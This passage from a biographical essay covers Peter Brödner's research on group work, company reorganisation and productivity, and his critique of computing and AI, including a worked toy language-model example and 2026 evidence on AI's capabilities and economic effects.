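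His definition covers only direct participation by individuals and groups. He treated works councils and trade unions as part of the legal framework, which he left out of the analysis. This is a notable gap in a theory of company change, because these bodies are employees' main protection when management uses a reorganisation to cut jobs.

### Why most companies did not change

Brödner conceded that the vast majority of firms had changed little beyond their rhetoric. Strohm and Kuark's case studies support this. Of 60 companies, they classed two as clearly "work-oriented", meaning decentralised and built on self-regulating groups with skilled tasks, and two more as leaning that way.

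Existing software was the most tangible obstacle. It was designed for the old division of labour, so a firm that formed islands might still have a planning system that scheduled every operation centrally. Power was a harder obstacle. A position in a company brings income, status and prospects, so a head of planning has good reason to resist handing the department's work to the islands.

Brödner thought the deepest cause was what he called the formative context, the background knowledge and habits that people in a firm share without noticing. An organisation chart may let the pump group decide its own sequence of jobs, but if everyone has asked the foreman for twenty years, a worker who doesn't ask feels presumptuous. Managers can't redesign this habit as they can the chart, because people formed it unintentionally by working together and can change it only by learning together. Brödner thought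 that change programmes typically failed because managers neglected this shared learning.

The account is plausible but hard to refute, because whenever a reorganisation fails, one can say afterwards that the formative context had not changed. It also assumes that most firms would have gained by changing, a claim that surveys would have to test.

### What surveys and car plants showed

In autumn 1995 the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (ISI) in Karlsruhe surveyed the German capital-goods industry. It wrote to 7,150 firms and received 1,305 usable answers. Lay, Dreher and Kinkel compared plants with and without various new methods in *Neue Produktionskonzepte leisten einen Beitrag zur Sicherung des Standorts Deutschland*. Value added per employee was 8.5% higher in plants with group work, 9.5% higher in plants that gave workers broader tasks, and 17.5% higher in plants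 that had decentralised planning decisions.

Plants that combined measures did better, as Brödner's model predicts. Those with group work, broader tasks, decentralised decisions and production divided by product line reached 154,000 DM per employee, against 117,000 DM in plants with none of these. This lead of just over 30% is commercially important and comes from a far larger sample than the machine-tool comparison, but it is much smaller than the 200% lead, or threefold productivity, that Brödner had reported.

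Cause and effect are also uncertain, since better-run plants may adopt more new methods. Lay and colleagues thought the methods probably caused the gains, because firms in their case studies usually reorganised in response to a productivity crisis and so had probably started from behind. Some of their other results fit Brödner's theory less well. Plants with quality circles, which he considered weak, were 11% ahead, a larger lead than plants with group work had. Plants that had cut their stocks between production steps or arranged just-in-time deliveries from suppliers had the largest leads, at 19% each, and neither method requires workers to manage themselves.

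The benefits of group work also varied with the type of firm. Among medium-sized firms that built complex machines to order, those with group work had throughput times more than 30% shorter, but no less scrap. Lay and colleagues suggest that the skilled workers in such firms already cared about quality. Among small firms that built simpler machines in medium series, those with group work had much less scrap, but no measurable difference in throughput time.

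Wompel, a colleague in Gelsenkirchen, posed a sharper challenge in *Das "Wundermittel" Gruppenarbeit zwischen Wirtschaftlichkeit und Rationalisierung* (1995). She drew on works newspapers, leaflets, and interviews with managers, works councillors and employees at German car manufacturers. She accepted that group work could raise productivity by 20% to 30%, but found no manufacturer that had achieved significant, lasting improvements in working conditions.

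Companies had cut staff and shortened the time for each task while adding duties. Group meetings were moved to breaks or after hours. Groups became responsible for output and costs without the training or authority to influence them, and members began to pressure colleagues who were ill, older or slower. Some firms then cited the resulting problems as a reason to return to short, repetitive assembly-line tasks. Wompel attributed the productivity gains partly to harder work and the fear of unemployment, and ruled out better motivation as a cause.

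Wompel's exploratory study covered selected plants, so it can't show how common each abuse was, and car assembly differs greatly from building machines in small batches. Brödner could also answer that these companies had left out participation. Wompel agrees that managers failed to involve employees from the start, and like him she blames company cultures that hardly change. But her findings weaken the hope that the economic case for group work would also bring humane work, because a firm that can get the productivity without better conditions has no competitive reason to provide them.

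Brödner came to take the problem of work intensity seriously, and in 2002 he and the Swedish researcher Jan Forslin published a chapter on why it had become an issue again. In his 2007 retrospective, *From Taylorism to competence-based production*, Brödner describes a period of confusion and experiment after the failure of computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM). He writes that production strategies based on workers' competence did emerge, but that they contrasted sharply with most company reorganisations, which he considered less sustainable.

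### Leaving the institute and the later advice

Sources give different dates for the end of Brödner's post because he left in stages. The institute held a farewell symposium on 11 July 2003. According to Knuth's *Zur aktuellen Entwicklung des Instituts*, he began the release phase of his partial retirement at the end of August. In this phase, German employees no longer work but remain formally employed, which presumably explains why Hirsch-Kreinsen and the University of Siegen date his retirement to 2005.

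In 2002 the Science Council, which advises German governments on research, praised the Institute for Work and Technology's consulting but criticised it for publishing little in refereed journals. The state then announced lasting budget cuts of 30%. Knuth reports that the institute could not afford an equivalent successor to Brödner and gave up a planned research unit on computer-mediated work. The institute no longer had a unit whose core subject was the design of technology.

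Paul and Latniak edited the symposium papers as a Festschrift, a volume in a scholar's honour. *Perspektiven der Gestaltung von Arbeit und Technik* (2004), the Institut Arbeit und Technik's press release for the volume, lists Pekruhl, Kötter and Hirsch-Kreinsen among the contributors, as well as Lay and Dreher from the Fraunhofer survey. It also reports Brödner's proposal to apply the idea of sustainability to work, so that firms would preserve and develop people's abilities instead of using them up.

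In a 2008 essay, Brödner drew on his experience with company change to advise firms to introduce new systems and ways of working gradually, in short, manageable cycles of revision. The pump company, for instance, might set up one island with a simple planning tool, let the group use it for two months, and then change both the tool and the rules before starting a second island. This fits his theory of resistance, because people can learn new habits only by working in the new way, and nobody can predict exactly what they will learn.

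Hirsch-Kreinsen doubted that the advice was practical and asked whether it would overwhelm most companies, particularly small and medium-sized ones, which lack the necessary understanding, staff and methods. Even a modest cycle takes skilled people away from production to discuss it, and a workshop with 30 employees may have nobody to lead the discussion.

Hirsch-Kreinsen also raised an objection of principle, asking whether Brödner's call for a comprehensive, systematic and participatory procedure brought back the belief that a company can be planned and steered. Brödner had spent decades criticising the belief that experts can model and control human work. The objection applies more to the six-part model, which requires a firm to change almost everything in a coordinated way, than to short cycles, in which the firm expects to correct its first plan. Hirsch-Kreinsen also offered a kinder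 reading, that Brödner deeply trusted people's ability to learn.

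## Teaching in Siegen and the critique of computing and artificial intelligence

Brödner began teaching at the University of Siegen around the time he retired from the institute in Gelsenkirchen. Hirsch-Kreinsen dates his lectureship in business informatics to 2004, while his university staff page, *Prof. Dr. Peter Brödner*, lists teaching "IT in organisations" among his activities since 2005. The university made him an honorary professor on 30 October 2014. The next day he gave a talk there on Industrie 4.0, the German label for factories built on networked machines and data.

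In Siegen, Brödner worked with Volker Wulf, Markus Rohde and Gunnar Stevens. In 2009 the four wrote a conference paper on designing software for "social practice", the shared routines of people who work together. In 2016 they published an article on "Grounded Design" with M. Betz. Brödner later cited this article for the idea that a tool makes work more effective the better it suits the situation and the more thoroughly its users have made it their own.

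He and Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski edited a 2020 conference volume on the future of work for the Leibniz-Sozietät, a learned society in Berlin of which Brödner is a member. *»Künstliche Intelligenz«* (Brödner 2023), a collection of his essays on AI, summarises his own chapter, which deals with the mental strain on experts who have to perform under pressure while using software that gives uncertain results. He proposed banning such systems until they can explain their behaviour well enough in a given work situation.

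### The computer as a semiotic machine

The theory behind this goes back to Brödner's 1997 book "Der überlistete Odysseus" ("Odysseus Outwitted"). Odysseus stands for human skill and cunning. According to Hirsch-Kreinsen, Brödner argues that the way people have developed these gifts has left them caught in systems of their own making. Brödner blames the belief that experts can fully model human work, which he also saw behind Taylorism. The book already criticised neural networks, but few people were interested in AI at the time, and Brödner recalls little response.

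In later essays he explained in more detail what goes wrong. An invented example of a factory that buys software to manage its stock of ball bearings illustrates the steps.

Analysts first watch the storekeeper and write down part of what she does as rules, such as reordering when fewer than 15 bearings are left. They miss some things she knows but may never have put into words, such as that one supplier is always late in August. Brödner also valued this tacit knowledge in machinists, and he takes the idea from the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi.

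A programmer then turns the rules into an algorithm. If the storekeeper enters 12 bearings and another 8, the circuits transform one pattern of electrical signals into another, and "20" appears on the screen.

Brödner explains what happens next using an idea from the American logician Charles S. Peirce, who described a sign as a relation between three things: a physical mark, here the "20"; an object, the bearings on the shelf; and the meaning that somebody gives to this relation in a particular activity, for instance that the order can go out today. Only the mark is left inside the computer. Brödner calls the computer a semiotic machine, a machine for processing signs, because it handles marks by rules while people supply the meaning.

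Finally, people have to learn to work with the system, and this changes the work that the analysts described. Once the sales staff can see 20 bearings on screen, they start promising them to customers. The storekeeper can no longer assume that all 20 are available, and the reorder rule is out of date. The factory will benefit only if the two departments agree on what the number means and adjust how they work. In Brödner's view, the value of a computer system to an organisation depends on this learning and adjustment.

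### The productivity paradox

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brödner's theory offers an explanation. Describing work precisely enough for a program takes a lot of skilled effort, and the new system then changes that work. When a firm saves time on a narrow task, it often spends the saved time on extra functions and more complicated software.

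His best evidence comes from comparisons between firms, which differed widely in performance even when they had similar software and markets. He quotes the economist Dale Jorgenson and colleagues, who concluded in 2008 that firms usually need large additional investments in organisation, working practices and skills. This agrees well with the theory, but it also means that computers raise productivity in firms that make those investments.

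Brödner's claim that computers have brought no additional productivity growth to whole economies is weaker. Jorgenson's own research credited information technology with much of the faster American productivity growth after 1995, so the paradox holds better for some periods than for others.

### Waves of enthusiasm and Industrie 4.0

In his 2017 essay *Die dritte Welle der »automatischen Fabrik«*, Brödner counts three waves of enthusiasm for the automatic factory, about 30 years apart. The first came in 1950, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a plant with a computer as its brain and sensors as its sense organs. The second, in the 1980s, brought expert systems and computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), with the slogan that experts leave but expert systems stay. The third was Industrie 4.0.

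Brödner thinks the pattern repeats because of how people talk about computers. After a striking demonstration, they speak of "brains" or "learning" and expect the computer to have the other abilities of a person who could do the same thing. These expectations attract money, but when the system fails in ordinary use, its promoters say it needs more research, and hardly anyone considers that the approach itself might be wrong.

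Three waves are a small sample, and each produced useful machines. Brödner credits the lasting successes to "intelligence amplification" (IA), his later name for the worker-centred path, in contrast to AI that replaces people. His examples include design software, the internet and e-mail, though he describes e-mail as a fully automated postal system. If automation is reclassified as amplification once it works, historical evidence can hardly disprove his view.

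His technical objection to Industrie 4.0 is more specific. Its planners wanted machines, workpieces and stores to coordinate themselves through software agents, programs that exchange data and adapt to what happens. Such a system has a changing internal state:

output = G(input, state)

next state = Z(input, state)

Suppose an agent accepts a rush order on Monday. A tool breaks on Tuesday, so the agent raises its estimate of how long such jobs take, and on Thursday it refuses an identical order. The agent followed a rule at every step, but the foreman sees only that it answered identical orders differently. Brödner objects that people cannot plan their work around such an agent, and that nobody has settled who is liable when it causes damage. He wants displays that let users inspect the machine's state and methods in as much detail as they need. These would show the foreman why the answers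 differed, though this gets harder as the number of agents grows.

In "The Second Machine Age" (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made the opposing case, though not in reply to Brödner. They argued that computers had become so powerful, cheap and widespread that inventors could combine digital ideas almost without limit. They also warned of markets in which one firm takes everything and of growing income gaps. If they were right, the disappointing productivity figures of earlier decades would be a poor guide to the future.

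Brödner conceded in 2015 that greater computing power had made new applications possible, and he found "second machine age" a more accurate label than "fourth industrial revolution". But he was unimpressed by the book's examples, Google's self-driving car and IBM's question-answering system Watson. Each had taken thousands of person-years of work on one narrow task, so success there gave little reason to expect success elsewhere. He was right about Watson, which IBM tried to sell for cancer research and other fields. Several cancer centres gave up on it, and IBM sold its Watson health business in 2022.

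At the award ceremony in 2014, Hirsch-Kreinsen accepted that the basic logic of computing, with the limits Brödner described, had not changed. But he asked whether the sheer quantity of computing was about to bring about a qualitative change, with unfamiliar risks and perhaps new opportunities. Brödner wrote in 2023 that, apart from better software engineering and much faster hardware, computing had seen no fundamentally new theoretical insight since its early days. This hardly answers Hirsch-Kreinsen, who had already granted the point about theory and was asking what people could do with the machines.

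### A language model with three words

The 2023 collection appeared a few months after the release of ChatGPT and combines nine earlier essays with a long new introduction. One of the essays, from 2017, has "super-intelligent" machines in its title but deals mainly with software agents in factories. In it, Brödner argues that a neural network is only as good as its training data, that its results are only probable, and that data about past behaviour are a doubtful guide to people who keep changing what they do.

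In the essay, Brödner also criticizes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who thought it legitimate to say that a machine has beliefs or intentions when this helps people understand, predict or repair it. Brödner calls this an absurd pretence of explanation because it leaves the actual process as obscure as before. But McCarthy was claiming that such descriptions are useful, and a description can help someone predict what a machine will do without revealing how it works.

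In the introduction Brödner uses a very small language model to show that there is no mystery inside. The model takes one word and calculates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to appear with it. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "machine", "runs" and "stops", and the given word is "machine". The model stores this word as a list of numbers, say h = (1, 2). It also holds a second list for every word it might predict. To get a word's score u, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

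p_j = exp(u_j) / Σ exp(u_k)

Here exp(u) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power u, and the sum runs over all three words.

| Word | Stored list | Score u | exp(u) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runs | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| stops | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| machine | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

Training adjusts the lists. If the next example in the training text is "machine stops", the model gave "stops" too little probability. The training program moves the list for "stops" slightly towards (1, 2) and the other two away from it, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.1, this correction raises the probability of "stops" from 24% to 39%. The full method also adjusts the list for "machine" and repeats the procedure over an enormous amount of text.

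Nothing in this arithmetic refers to an actual machine, and Brödner concludes that the resulting text only appears to have meaning. The calculation is correct, and current language models still turn scores into probabilities this way. But engineers developed the one-word method to produce useful lists of numbers for words, not to write text. It gives "stops" the same probability whether the previous sentence was about a power cut or a successful repair.

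A current model takes in thousands of words at once, keeps track of their order, and passes them through many layers that recalculate each word's numbers based on the others. Brödner mentions that larger systems add further components, but his example omits these, as well as the later training in which developers reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Current models can also work through a problem in many intermediate steps, run code and correct their mistakes. The small model shows what kind of operation a computer performs, but is a poor guide to what billions of such operations can achieve.

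### Meaning and reliability

Brödner draws two conclusions from the small model. The first is philosophical, that computation has no meaning of its own. This follows almost directly from Peirce's concept of the sign, provided that only people taking part in a social practice can assign meaning. A critic could object that Brödner quotes with approval the idea that meaning is use, and that a language model's numbers encode in great detail how people use words. He would answer that use involves a living body that acts in the world and has needs, which no amount of text can replace. Because the dispute is about what meaning is, the quality of a chatbot's answers cannot settle it.

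Brödner's other, empirical conclusion is that the content of the output is questionable and unreliable because meaning plays no part in the calculation. He allows that neural networks can be useful for special tasks, such as sorting good parts from bad in quality control, if someone checks each case carefully. Early versions of ChatGPT did often produce made-up information. But output can be reliable even when meaning plays no part in the calculation, as with a pocket calculator, which people rightly trust.

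By 2026 there was strong evidence against the empirical claim, at least in mathematics. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies two other central conjectures of analysis. OpenAI announced it in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" and published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

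This is hard to reconcile with Brödner's view that computers only carry out what people have already thought. People designed the model and its training, but nobody had thought of this proof. Brödner had also argued that machines lack the creativity Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. Gödel found a way to write statements about arithmetic as numbers, and used it to construct a formula that means "this formula cannot be proved in this system". If the system is free of contradictions, the formula is true but cannot be proved in it. Brödner sees this construction as a creative act that no formal procedure could achieve. However, Gödel's theorem limits what a given formal system can prove. It does not prevent a machine from finding a difficult proof that exists, or show that people are free of similar limits.

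Mathematics is a favourable case because a checker can reject a wrong proof. Brödner's worry about users who cannot tell good results from bad applies more strongly to tasks without such a test, such as writing a letter to a customer or planning the reorganisation of a warehouse.

Brödner closes his introduction with the fall of three AI "monuments": Watson, the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. In the 2017 essay he wrote that the chess champion Garry Kasparov, after losing to Deep Blue, beat a machine of similar strength with the help of a simpler computer. The Kasparov article he quotes in 2023 instead describes a 1998 event in which both players used PCs. Kasparov did report that a strong player with a weak laptop could beat the chess computer Hydra, which supports the case for amplification.

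The Go example is from 2023, when the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat two leading programs by slowly surrounding their stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board. Brödner stresses that Pelrine played without direct help from a computer. But researchers had used a program to find the weakness he exploited, so this victory also depended on both people and machines.

### Productivity in 2026

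Brödner's economic argument has held up better than his account of what the machines can do. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines", published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These are effects of spending, which can raise GDP without making any office or factory more efficient. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". In August, the consultancy McKinsey had reported in "The state of AI in 2026" that 37% of the companies it surveyed saw some effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had stopped growing.

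AI had become far more capable than Brödner thought possible, but the measured economic gains remained small. His theory, in which the benefit depends on how firms reorganise around a system, can explain this. But firms may also need more time, or competition may force them to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, which would not show up in profits. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare companies that use the same AI systems but have changed their organisation to different degrees.
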